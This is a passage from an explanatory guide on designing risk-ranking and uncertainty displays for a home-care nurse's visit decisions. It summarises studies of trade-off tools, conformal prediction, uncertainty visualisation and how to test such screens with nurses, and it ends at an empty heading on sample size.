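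*Orbit* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the first kind, built for teams that design product rankings for online shops, where clicks, sales, relevance and customer ratings conflict. When a user changes how these aims are combined, the screen updates the overall measures and shows the old and new rankings for real searches side by side. The researchers tested Orbit with 12 practitioners, who each spent 25 minutes on a task with it and 25 on a similar task with their usual programming notebooks. In one task, a colleague had complained that a search for 30-quart coolers returned other sizes.

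| Measure (average per person unless stated) | Orbit | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Different trade-offs examined | 10.8 | 3.8 |
| Trade-offs that changed the aims themselves, not just their weights | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Checks beyond the overall measures and the example supplied | 12.4 | 0.6 |
| Spoken mentions of trade-offs, all participants together | 28 | 15 |
| Participants who found trade-offs easy to understand | 91% | 50% |

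Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the resulting rankings were better, because that would have meant deciding in advance how much each aim counts. It is reasonable to want people who set weights to examine more trade-offs, but doing so doesn't guarantee a wiser choice. Every participant rated the side-by-side view as very or extremely important. A manager who sets the nurse's weights could use the same kind of view, showing last week's patients in the old and new orders and marking anyone who gains or loses a visit.

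### Marking conflicts

Even with agreed weights, the nurse should know when the order of two patients is open to argument. *Within the MDT Room* (2026) describes a tool for diagnosing rare diseases in which several AI agents debate a case. The tool shows each disagreement on a card, which links to the disputed evidence and lets doctors compare how each side used it. It lists unresolved disagreements separately from resolved ones, so doctors don't review the same one twice.

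The nurse's tool could do something similar, and a single note beside the group competing for the second visit is enough: "A, B and F are close. The order depends on how much falls count." Warnings for every pair in which each patient is worse off on some indicator would flag nine of the 15 pairs in the caseload of six, and nurses would soon ignore the warnings.

### Plotting two aims as two axes

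A designer can also show a trade-off on a scatter plot, with fall risk on the horizontal axis, medication errors on the vertical axis, and a dot for each patient. E is above and to the right of B, so E is worse off on both. A is at the bottom right and F at the top left, so choosing between them means deciding which problem matters more.

The plot leaves out the third indicator. G, at 30 for falls and 20 for medication errors, looks like one of the least needy patients but has the highest nutrition rating of the six. *Visualization Psychology for Eye Tracking Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which such plots worked well for comparing distances in two dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose to eight, people did significantly better with parallel coordinates, which give each indicator its own axis and join each case's values with a line. Software can combine many indicators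 into two axes, but Oral and colleagues report that decision-makers dislike this because they can no longer read any single value.

Dividing the plot into coloured boxes turns it into a risk matrix, like the grid that Utah's courts use for bail, and brings back the problem of arbitrary cut-offs. One way to test such a grid is to check that a small change in one rating never moves a case straight from the lowest class to the highest.

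Two-axis plots are more useful for choosing a policy than for choosing a patient. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) tested interfaces that showed trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness, across many models that predict reoffending. It found the approach promising for helping novices and experts understand the trade-offs and pick a model that matched their values. The nurse's manager could use such a plot to compare sets of weights, for example by how many patients at high risk of falling, and how many with poor nutrition, the nurse would visit under each set.

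### The nurse's screen, redrawn

Suppose the agency weights falls at 0.5, medication errors at 0.3 and nutrition at 0.2. It also requires a phone call that morning for any single rating of 80 or more, regardless of who gets the visit. The patients are invented, as are the usual ranges and causes below.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Usual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall need | 52 | 40 | 10 to 40 |
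| Falls (half the total) | **90, in red: phone this morning** | 40 | 10 to 45 |
| Medication errors (three-tenths) | 10 | 40 | 5 to 30 |
| Nutrition (one-fifth) | 20: lost 4% of weight | 40: lost 8% of weight | 10 to 35 |
| Close call | Worse on falls | Worse on medication errors and nutrition | |
| What could change | New sleeping tablet | Two pillboxes in use | |
| Not assessed | Loneliness, strain on the family, whether a visit would help | Same | |

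The overall score is at the top because the agency has settled the weights and the nurse, who opens the screen after reading the referral, has only minutes. The weights appear beside the ratings so that she can explain the order to a family. She can't change the weights, but she can correct a rating that she knows to be wrong.

The rows keep the same order for every patient, with the most heavily weighted indicator first. B has a 40 for medication errors, nutrition and falls, and the usual-range column shows that the first two are high for this agency while the third is not. The screen uses colour only for the one figure that requires immediate action, and that figure's cell states the action.

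The "close call" row appears when a weighting that the agency's nurses consider reasonable would reverse the order. Here, if medication errors and nutrition stayed weighted three to two, B would overtake A once falls counted for less than about 34% of the total. The row on what could change follows a request from the Sydney staff, who wanted a falls dashboard to show risks they could act on. Nurses may also use it to decide whom to visit, since a phone call might be enough to stop a sleeping tablet, while sorting out two pillboxes probably has to be done in person.

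The nurse can select a rating to open the records behind it, but the main screen already shows everything she needs for an ordinary choice. It has no trend lines, because three curves for each patient would make it harder for her to compare them. If nurses keep opening the records to see whether a rating has risen, the agency should add last week's figure beside it. The screen still doesn't show how reliable each rating is.

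## Working out uncertainty and showing it to frontline users

The redrawn screen shows Patient A's overall need as 52 and Patient B's as 40, but not how far off either figure might be. Before adding a margin of error, the designer has to work out what is uncertain, because the nurse can act on some kinds of uncertainty and not others. She can phone a family about an outdated record, but she can't find out that way whether a patient with a one-in-three chance of falling will fall.

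### Five sources of doubt

| Source of doubt | Example | Can software compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the outcome | Of 100 patients like B, 35 will fall and 65 won't | Yes; a well-calibrated probability expresses it |
| Error in the estimated probability | B's 35% might really be 25% or 45% | Partly, by fitting the model many times |
| Missing or old data on the case | Nobody has updated A's medication record since March | Partly, by trying a range of plausible values |
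| A case unlike the training data | B uses a wheelchair, and few patients in the training data did | Partly, by counting similar patients |
| Disputed weights | Nurses disagree about how many missed meals are as bad as a fall | No, but it can recalculate the order under each set of weights |

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest explaining a 30% risk of dying within five years as 30 deaths among 100 people with the same characteristics. Nobody can tell a patient whether they will be one of the 30. Similarly, a 35% predicted risk of falling for B is not wrong just because B doesn't fall.

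The estimated probability can be off because a model learns from a limited set of records. The usual way to measure this error is bootstrapping. The team draws records at random from its training data, allowing repeats, then refits the model and notes the risk it gives for B. After a few hundred rounds, the middle 95% of those risks form an interval. In an example from Riley and colleagues, CRASH, a tool for patients with brain injuries, gives a 54-year-old a 59% chance of death or severe disability at six months, with an interval from 48% to 69%. Any risk in that range is high, so the interval hardly matters. With an interval from 8% to 89%, the doctor would know almost nothing about the patient's risk.

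Close to a threshold, a small error can change the advice. In another example from Riley and colleagues, a patient would choose a biopsy for prostate cancer if the risk were 5% or more. The model's formula gives 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap rounds is 4.7%. They prefer the average, and also suggest working out what share of the rounds falls on each side of the threshold, since a 60–40 split could be a good reason to get more information before deciding.

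Bootstrapping assumes that the team would build the same kind of model from the same kind of data every time. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. To estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, they built models in 594 ways, varying the method, measurements, handling of missing data and source hospital. They repeated each way with 100 random samples of patients, which produced 59,400 models, and applied every model to the same 100 patients.

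When only the sample varied, the 95% range of predicted risks for a patient averaged 22 percentage points with 400 training records and 4 points with 10,000. When everything varied, the range averaged 39 points even with 10,000 records, and for one patient it was 99 points. At the usual 10% threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about a patient. The average AUROC, a measure of ranking, stayed at 0.92 to 0.93 throughout, so it did not reveal this variation. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, an older study of heart disease in English primary care, estimated that 3.8 million patients could be wrongly classed as needing statins, depending on the model.

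An interval from bootstrapping alone is usually too narrow. A team can widen it by including a few other reasonable versions of the model, but can't try them all. Barreñada and colleagues still think models with this uncertainty are worth using, because a tool can improve decisions on average even if it isn't reliable for any one patient.

When data are missing, software can fill the gap with several plausible values and recalculate with each. In the ovarian data, 31% of patients had no result for a blood marker, and the researchers predicted it from the other measurements. This works if patients with a missing value resemble otherwise similar patients who have one. In home care they may not, since a patient may have no recorded weight because they refuse to let staff in. An old value looks the same as a current one, so the software should at least show its date.

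Riley and colleagues note that estimates are less certain for people with unusual combinations of characteristics. A team can measure how much information from similar patients supports a prediction, and Barreñada and colleagues suggest withholding any prediction supported by the equivalent of fewer than 10 such patients. But software can compare patients only on the characteristics it records. If a hospital's model is used in home care, where rugs and stairs cause many falls, it may not flag B as unusual.

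Disagreement about the weights doesn't produce a margin of error, because there is no true weight to estimate. The "close call" row on the nurse's screen already covers this disagreement and should stay separate from any interval.

### The margin of error around a gap of 12

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nurse's ratings has a standard error of 9, meaning that a rating is typically about 9 points from the patient's true level. A team could estimate its own standard error by having two nurses rate the same 50 patients on the same day and dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √2. This captures disagreement between nurses but misses mistakes that both make.

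If the errors in the three ratings are independent, the standard error of the weighted total is:

SE = √(0.5² × 9² + 0.3² × 9² + 0.2² × 9²) = 9 × √0.38 ≈ 5.5

The standard error of each total is 5.5, which is below 9 because errors in different ratings partly cancel out. The gap between A and B contains the errors of both totals, so its standard error is √(5.5² + 5.5²), or about 7.8. The 95% interval for the gap is 12 ± 1.96 × 7.8, or about −3 to 27.

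A nurse who has to choose between A and B would be wrong to treat them as tied just because the interval includes zero. If the errors follow a bell curve and she knows nothing else about the patients, there is a 94% chance that A's true total is higher. The interval is more useful for deciding whether to find out more before setting off.

Showing a separate interval for each patient would make the confusion worse. Patient A's interval would run from 41 to 63 and patient B's from 29 to 51. The intervals overlap by 10 points, so the patients would look hard to tell apart even though A very probably ranks above B.

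The errors may not be independent. If the same rushed visit produced A's ratings for medication and nutrition, both may be too low. When every pair of errors within a patient has correlation r, the standard error of the total is 9 × √(0.38 + 0.62r).

| Correlation between a patient's errors | Standard error of a total | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap | Chance that A is truly ahead |
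|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 7.8 | −3 to 27 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 10.6 | −9 to 33 | 87% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 12.7 | −13 to 37 | 83% |

An error that affects both patients equally doesn't change the gap between them. If the falls model overrates everyone living at home by 10 points, both totals are 5 points too high and A still leads by 12. Treating such errors as independent between patients would make the gap look less certain than it is.

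Simulation handles all of this without formulas. The software makes 1,000 versions of the caseload, adding random errors of the right size and correlation to every rating, and counts how often each patient comes in the top two. It can also keep ratings within the scale, which the simple formula does not (the interval for A's fall rating of 90 would run up to 108). Counting the top two also directs attention to whether A, at 52, is ahead of F, at 41, which is what the nurse needs to know. The order of A and E, at 63, doesn't matter because both get a visit either way.

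### Eight ways to show doubt

Suppose the model behind B's fall rating gives a 35% chance of a fall in the next six months, with an interval from 22% to 50%. The designer could show this in several ways, each with its own risk of misreading.

| Display | What the nurse might see | What she might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 35% chance of a fall | The software is only 35% sure of its answer |
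| Frequency | 35 in 100 patients like B will fall | 35 of her own patients will fall |
| Interval | 22% to 50% | The top of the range is the forecast |
| Dot plot | 20 dots, 7 of them filled in | Each dot is a patient from the records |
| Verbal label | "May fall" | Whatever "may" means to her |
| Band | Medium | B is clearly different from a patient in the high band |
| Prediction set | Likely cause of last fall: sleeping tablet or low blood pressure | The two causes are equally likely, and nothing else is possible |
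| No score | "Not enough data to rate falls" | B is not at risk of falling |

Researchers have seen professionals misread intervals, and an experiment with doctors suggests that people misread missing scores. The other entries are inferences from what each format leaves out.

A band doesn't show how uncertain it is that a case near the boundary belongs in it. If the agency called a total of 50 or more "high", A's total of 52 would be labelled high. With a standard error of 5.5, there is a 36% chance that A's true total is below 50.

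Small changes in how a system words its uncertainty can change how people respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reviews earlier research in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it wrote "I'm not sure, but..." than when it wrote "there is an uncertainty, but...". *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

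Dot plots come from older work on general audiences. In 2016 Kay and colleagues displayed predicted bus arrival times as stacked dots, each standing for one equally likely arrival time, so that passengers could count dots to judge their chances of missing the bus. People estimated the probabilities somewhat more consistently with dots than with smooth curves, but the task was very different from a nurse's choice between patients. A few medical tools show a spread of possible values. *Highlighting uncertainty in clinical risk prediction* describes a calculator for emergency abdominal surgery, built from data on 127,134 operations, that displays a distribution of the patient's risk of death instead of one figure.

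### Ward managers and the uncertainty band

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test of intervals. In a German hospital, 16 staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, saw forecasts of how much care a ward would need and how many nurses would be absent. Everyone used three versions. The first showed only a forecast line, the second added a shaded band for the 95% interval, and the third also showed how last month's forecasts had turned out. A note explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

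The researchers asked which days met certain descriptions and scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 meant naming exactly the right days.

| Average result | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on which someone should change the rota | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Days with the lowest care demand | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Days when the demand forecast was least uncertain | Not asked | 0.38 | 0.28 |
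| Days when the absence forecast was most uncertain | Not asked | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in their decisions (1 to 7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

Staff read the forecasts well but had trouble with the uncertainty. Even after reading the note, they often picked the day when the band was highest instead of the day when it was widest. Some confused the band with the forecast itself. Of 44 comments about the uncertainty display, 23 were negative and five positive. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested planning extra staff on days when the absence forecast was uncertain.

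Participants' confidence fell significantly when the band appeared. Adding the past record seemed to restore some of it, but that difference could be due to chance, and everyone saw this version last, when they had the most practice. More confident participants did not do better on the questions.

Showing uncertainty had little chance to improve decisions in the experiment. The screen already highlighted the days that needed action, and nobody had to decide how many spare nurses to schedule, a decision that a wide uncertainty band should have affected. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend, but did not test, coloured categories, a written warning when uncertainty passes a threshold, or details that open on request, with a suggested action attached. Their review also describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues on skin cancer screening, in which expressing a model's uncertainty as a frequency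 helped people judge when to rely on the model.

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) reports a survey of 42 nurses about a home-monitoring tool. They had mixed views of a prediction shown without an interval and disliked a conventional interval around it, but responded better to a narrower interval built with a calibration method. One commented that a smaller range would make them more inclined to use the tool for diagnosis. Nurses can see how wide an interval is but not whether it accurately reflects the uncertainty, so a team that relied on their ratings might choose one that is too narrow.

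### Marking doubt in a language model's answer

A language model's answer contains many claims, so a designer can show uncertainty for the whole answer, for each step in its reasoning or for single words. Villavicencio and colleagues compared these options with 192 people in the United States who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of AI answers, four of which were wrong. They could open links in the AI answers or search the web before deciding.

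| Average result | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Each reasoning step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Confidence in their own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Correct answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Shading doubtful words in red made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because the unshaded words came to look safe. People who saw a score for each reasoning step opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when the answer came without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They seem to have examined the AI's uncertainty scores instead of checking its answers against other sources.

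The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, a small model far behind current ones, and the researchers deliberately left its confidence figures uncorrected, although language models are often overconfident. Better-calibrated figures might have helped more. Even so, a designer should not assume that showing uncertainty in more detail will make users check more. In the nurse's case, a note asking for a physical check, such as "count the tablets", is safer than a percentage, which can make it seem that the checking has been done.

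### Probabilities shown to professionals

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with a reference image. Each judged 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI help. Half got plain yes-or-no advice on features such as colour and shape. The other half got a histogram of the probabilities the model produced over 50 runs, where a wider spread meant more uncertainty. The researchers made the AI wrong about the pill in 21% of cases, far more often than in normal use, to see how people handled its mistakes.

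The first two rows below are calculated from the rates that Lester and colleagues report for each kind of case.

| Out of 100 bottles, 24 with the wrong drug | No AI | Yes-or-no advice | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drugs that pharmacists approved | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Right drugs that they rejected | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Correct decisions | 91.3 | 94.2 | 93.1 |

Pharmacists with plain advice made slightly more correct decisions, but those with the histogram approved fewer wrong drugs. The histogram is better if approving a wrong drug is more than about twice as bad as a needless second check, which it surely is. But real pharmacies fill far fewer than 24 bottles in 100 with the wrong drug, so needless checks would make up a larger share of the mistakes there. Pharmacists with the histogram were also faster, except when the AI wrongly told them to reject the right drug.

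Lester and colleagues emphasise that the histogram protected pharmacists when the AI approved a wrong drug. Pharmacists caught 83.3% of these mistakes with the histogram and 76.7% with plain advice. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the figures amount to 25 catches out of 30 and 23 out of 30, a difference too fragile to base a design on.

Other experiments with probabilities found little effect on accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles alone or with four kinds of AI support. Accuracy was 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with support, and it did not differ significantly between a bare prediction and one with probabilities. People who saw probabilities did recover from wrong predictions most often, in 37.5% of cases compared with 16.2% for those who got written explanations, but they also agreed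 less often with correct predictions. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested five medical experts on images of blood cells. Although the experts could see an uncertainty score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, which would have encouraged the experts to agree.

### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of answers built to contain the right one at a stated rate. It suits questions with several possible answers. For a yes-or-no question such as whether B will fall, a cautious set would often read "fall or no fall", which would not help the user.

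Suppose a tool estimates the probability of each possible cause of a patient's last fall, and the agency wants a list that includes the true cause 90% of the time. Split conformal prediction is a common method for producing such a list.

1. Collect 99 past falls that the model did not learn from and whose cause a doctor has established.
2. For each, note the probability that the model gave to the true cause.
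3. Find the cut-off that 90 of those 99 probabilities reach. Suppose it is 0.20.
4. For a new patient, list every cause with a probability of at least 0.20.

If the model gives B probabilities of 0.50 for a sleeping tablet, 0.30 for low blood pressure, 0.15 for a loose rug and 0.05 for an infection, the list contains the sleeping tablet and low blood pressure. The nurse can tell from a long list that the model can't narrow down the cause.

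The 90% rate at which lists contain the true cause is an average over patients, and it holds only if new patients resemble past ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 falls have common causes and 100 have rare ones. If the lists contain the true cause for 855 of the falls with common causes and 45 of those with rare causes, the overall rate is 90%, but the rate for rare causes is only 45%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) confirmed that the average rate held on two medical image datasets. It also reported the rate separately by diagnosis and by list size, as any team should.

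The number of past cases matters too. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee is often quoted as if it held for any number of cases, which may lead inexperienced clinicians to trust tools calibrated on too few. The 90% is an average over all the sets of past cases the team might have collected. For one finished tool, the true rate varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points if the team used 99 cases and 6.5 points if it used 19.

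Strict guarantees about rare, serious errors need even more data. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 cases with no errors. For 5%, it needs 59. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested a method on three sets of medical images. The method could support a 5% limit on severe errors for two of them and a 1% limit for none, because there were too few severe cases. When it can't support a limit, it reports what it observed without a guarantee, which is a good model for other tools.

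In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman (2024) says conformal prediction appeals to people in medicine partly because doctors are used to listing several possible diagnoses. But users may take every listed answer seriously. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the answers of several experts and found that the sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

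Trials with people have been fairly encouraging. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomized trial in which the sets improved people's accuracy. *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 62 cardiologists reading recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group got a single suggested answer and the other got a set. The researchers staged this advice to look like the output of a working AI.

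Cardiologists who saw prediction sets were significantly more accurate than those who saw single answers. The gain was 0.53 standard deviations on complex cases, which means the average doctor with sets did better than about 70% of doctors with single answers. Among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience, the gain was 0.67. The advice was staged, so the trial shows what well-made sets can do. A real model's sets may be longer or omit the correct answer more often. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it is still unclear how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty, such as calibrated probabilities.

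### Showing no score at all

If a prediction is likely to be wrong, a tool can withhold it and leave the case to the user. Developers usually assume that the user will then decide as if there were no tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read about real patients with severe breathing problems, who could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and chose treatments for these conditions.

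Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. For a random half of them, the screen replaced the AI's wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". To imitate an imperfect filter, the screen also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld. These results cover only the conditions that the filter picked out.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Doubtful predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
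|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the extra needless treatment but did not reduce the missed treatment. Although clinicians had ticked a box confirming that the message was not an opinion either way, they may still have read it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or concentrated on the conditions for which the AI gave a figure. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

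A nurse who sees ratings for falls and nutrition but a blank for medication errors could assume the blank means there is no problem. The tool should therefore show what is missing and how to find out, as in "No medication record: ask to see the tablets".

### Did lower confidence lead to better decisions?

None of these experiments found that showing uncertainty made people more accurate. The ward managers lost confidence and read the forecasts about as well as before. People who saw uncertainty attached to a whole AI answer or to its reasoning steps trusted their own answers less and got no more of them right. Confidence doesn't always fall. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* tested an uncertainty display with nine physicians. The display raised their trust in the AI's outlines of diseased tissue from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut their average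 review from 45 to 39 seconds. Higher trust and faster reviews are an improvement only if the outlines were right.

Showing uncertainty helps users if it makes them doubt bad advice more than good, rather than lowering their confidence in all of it. Whether it does so depends on the model as well as the display. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people made decisions with one of five AIs. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. People's final accuracy with these four ranged from 67% to 78%, and was higher when the AI's confidence separated the answers better. People advised by the fifth AI, which was right only 55% of the time, also reached 78%.

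Users also need to be able to act on the uncertainty they are shown. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which showing an AI's confidence didn't improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. The nurse can go and check when the model is unsure because of an old record. If it is unsure because B's illness is rare, she may be no surer herself, and the screen should tell her whom to ask.

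Before drawing a display, a designer can check whether the model's uncertainty is higher for its wrong predictions than for its right ones. If it isn't, showing the uncertainty will only make users hesitate.

### Pairing each indicator with its own doubt

Clinicians want to know how certain a prediction is but have little time to read about it. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, six clinicians wanted an indication of certainty, one asking for "shades of confidence", and five wanted clear graphics with minimal text. For the nurse's caseload of six patients, an interval for every rating would add 36 numbers to a screen that now shows 18 ratings and six totals. These rules limit the addition to a few words.

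1. Show doubt only where it could change what the nurse does. The software can simulate the caseload and leave the screen alone if the same patients get the visits in, say, 90% of the versions. The agency has to choose that figure.
2. Look hardest at patients just below the cut-off. If A's medication record is out of date, the nurse will find out when she visits. Nobody will find out about F.
3. Write the note in the same cell as the rating, and give the cause and the remedy instead of a number: "last checked in March, ask about falls".
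4. Allow one note per patient, for the rating that adds the most doubt to the total. With equal standard errors, falls account for about two-thirds of the variance in the total, because of their weight. If a stale record raised the standard error for medication errors from 9 to 30, that rating would account for 78%.
5. Never leave a blank, and never average the remaining ratings as if the missing one didn't exist.
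6. When two patients are close, describe the comparison: "A is probably ahead of F". Two overlapping intervals would suggest a tie.
7. Use a frequency when the action depends on the probability of one event, and say which patients and what period it covers: "35 in 100 similar patients fall within six months".
8. Keep intervals and distributions on the page that opens behind a rating, with a worked example of how to read them.

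F's fall rating of 20 shows how the rules work together. F's total is 11.5 points below A's, and falls count for half, so F would overtake A if the true fall rating were above 43. One unrecorded fall since March could raise it that far. The screen would show "20: last checked in March, ask about falls". The nurse is already due to phone F that morning because of the 85 for medication errors, so she can ask about falls in the same call and correct the rating before she decides whom to visit.

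## Testing the display before and after it is used

The nurse's redrawn screen combines ideas from studies of recruiters, shoppers, pharmacists and social workers, but none of those studies tested this screen on this decision. Her agency can test it on past cases before anyone relies on it. After launch, the agency can learn more from the software's records of what nurses saw and did.

### Fixing the decision and the right answer

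A test needs a decision simple enough to grade. The agency could show each nurse two patients from past caseloads and ask which to visit that morning. It would then need to set a penalty for each mistake. One simple rule is to deduct the difference in need between the two patients when the nurse chooses the one with less need. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, visiting B before A loses 12 points, and visiting B before E loses 23.

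The right answer must not come from the tool, or nurses could get full marks by copying its total. Three experienced nurses who have not seen the tool's output could read each complete record, including facts learned later, and rate both patients on falls, medication and nutrition. The agency would then apply its weights to each nurse's ratings. If the resulting orders differ for a pair, either answer should count as correct. To avoid favouring screens with those weights built in, the team should also report results for the pairs in which one patient is worse off on all three risks.

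Testers should mark a choice by whether it was the best one given the information available, not by how it turned out. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) gives the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast and then sees no rain. Taking it could still have been the best choice given the forecast. Likewise, visiting A could be the best choice even if A would not have fallen.

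### What participants need to know

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call a decision bad only if the person had enough information to work out a better one. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out a better decision in at least one version of the task.

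| What to tell the nurses | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The possible actions | Some choose B because they assume they can phone A |
| The events that count | Some try to prevent falls and others any hospital stay |
| The pay-offs | Nurses who weigh mistakes differently from the researchers look biased |
| How common the events are and how often the tool is wrong | Nobody can work out how far to trust a rating |
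| How their choice affects the result | Nurses guess at a goal that the researchers never set |

Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented study of flight bookings. Booking a punctual flight earns 50 cents and booking a late one loses a dollar. Not booking loses 50 cents if the flight is punctual and earns 80 cents if it is late. Under those pay-offs, people should book only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%. A participant who doesn't know the pay-offs and treats both mistakes as equally bad would book at a 45% chance of delay, and the researchers would record an error.

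Leaving out how common the event is causes a similar problem. Suppose participants learn only that a model is 80% accurate, for late and punctual flights alike. Its delay predictions are correct 80% of the time if half of all flights are late, but only 31% of the time if one flight in ten is late.

Their other invented study shows people an election forecast and asks whether they would vote. Participants earn 25 cents whenever their candidate wins a simulated election, but voting is free and doesn't affect the simulation. The fictional researchers conclude that an animated chart leads to better voting decisions, although participants would earn the same whether or not they voted.

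A team can randomize nurses to find out which screen produces more correct choices without meeting all these conditions, but it must meet them to claim that nurses used a screen badly. Experienced nurses also bring their own beliefs about which patients fall, so the test should use real cases at realistic rates. Hullman and colleagues suggest collecting each person's own answer before showing the tool's, so that the analysis can account for those beliefs.

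### Choosing the versions and the cases

The test needs four groups of nurses: one with no tool, one with a single score, one with three ratings, and one with both the score and the ratings. Every nurse also sees the referral letter, as she would at work. Comparing the other groups with the one that has no tool shows whether any version is worth having. Comparing the combined screen with the score alone shows what the ratings add, and comparing it with the ratings alone shows what the score adds. The team can also work out, without any participants, how often the tool alone would have been right.

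Each nurse might judge 20 pairs.

- Ten ordinary pairs.
- Five pairs in which each patient is worse off on some rating, like A and B.
- Five pairs in which the tool puts the wrong patient first. Some of these errors should be visible on the screen, such as a rating from an old record, and others only in the referral letter.

Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating an ideal decision-maker before recruiting participants. If an ideal nurse would choose the same patients with one score as with three ratings, the test cases cannot reveal a benefit from the ratings, and the team should change the cases.

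Planting many errors in test cases makes it easier to see how nurses handle them, but it can distort the overall result. For example, a tool might be wrong in 25% of test cases but only 5% of real ones.

| Correct choices | One score | Three ratings |
|---|---|---|
| When the tool is right | 80% | 74% |
| When the tool is wrong | 30% | 50% |
| Overall in the test | 67.5% | 68% |
| Overall at the real error rate | 77.5% | 72.8% |

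The team should therefore report the two kinds of case separately, reweight the total, and tell nurses the error rate in the test. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers often told participants how accurate a model was and then showed them cases on which it did better or worse.

After their last decision, nurses should also estimate risks for a new set of patients on the same screen, so that the team can distinguish a change in the nurses' estimates from a change in how much weight they give to risk.

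### Measuring trust in the tool

If a nurse and the tool both choose A, her final choice doesn't show whether she relied on the tool. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that researchers need the person's decision both before and after seeing the advice. They can then sort each disagreement between the first decision and the advice into the four outcomes used in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025): the person keeps a right answer, gives up a right answer for wrong advice, accepts right advice, or rejects right advice.

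*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons for poor results. A person may follow the tool too often or too rarely, or may follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases.

Suppose nurses and the tool disagree on 300 pairs. The tool is right on 160 of the 200 pairs with up-to-date records, but on only 20 of the 100 pairs with old records.

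| Approach to the 300 disagreements | Right choices |
|---|---|
| Always follow the tool | 180 |
| Follow it only when records are up to date | 240 |
| Follow it half the time, choosing the best half | 210 |
| Follow it half the time, regardless of the records (what the nurses did) | 150 |

The nurses made fewer right choices than the tool alone. They lost 30 by following it in half of the disagreements instead of two-thirds, and another 60 by following it in the wrong disagreements. Telling them that the tool is usually right addresses the first loss, and putting the date of the record beside each rating addresses the second.

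Asking for a first answer may make nurses think harder than they would at work. To test this, the team could ask only a random half of each arm for a first answer and see whether the two halves make different final choices.

### How many nurses the test needs

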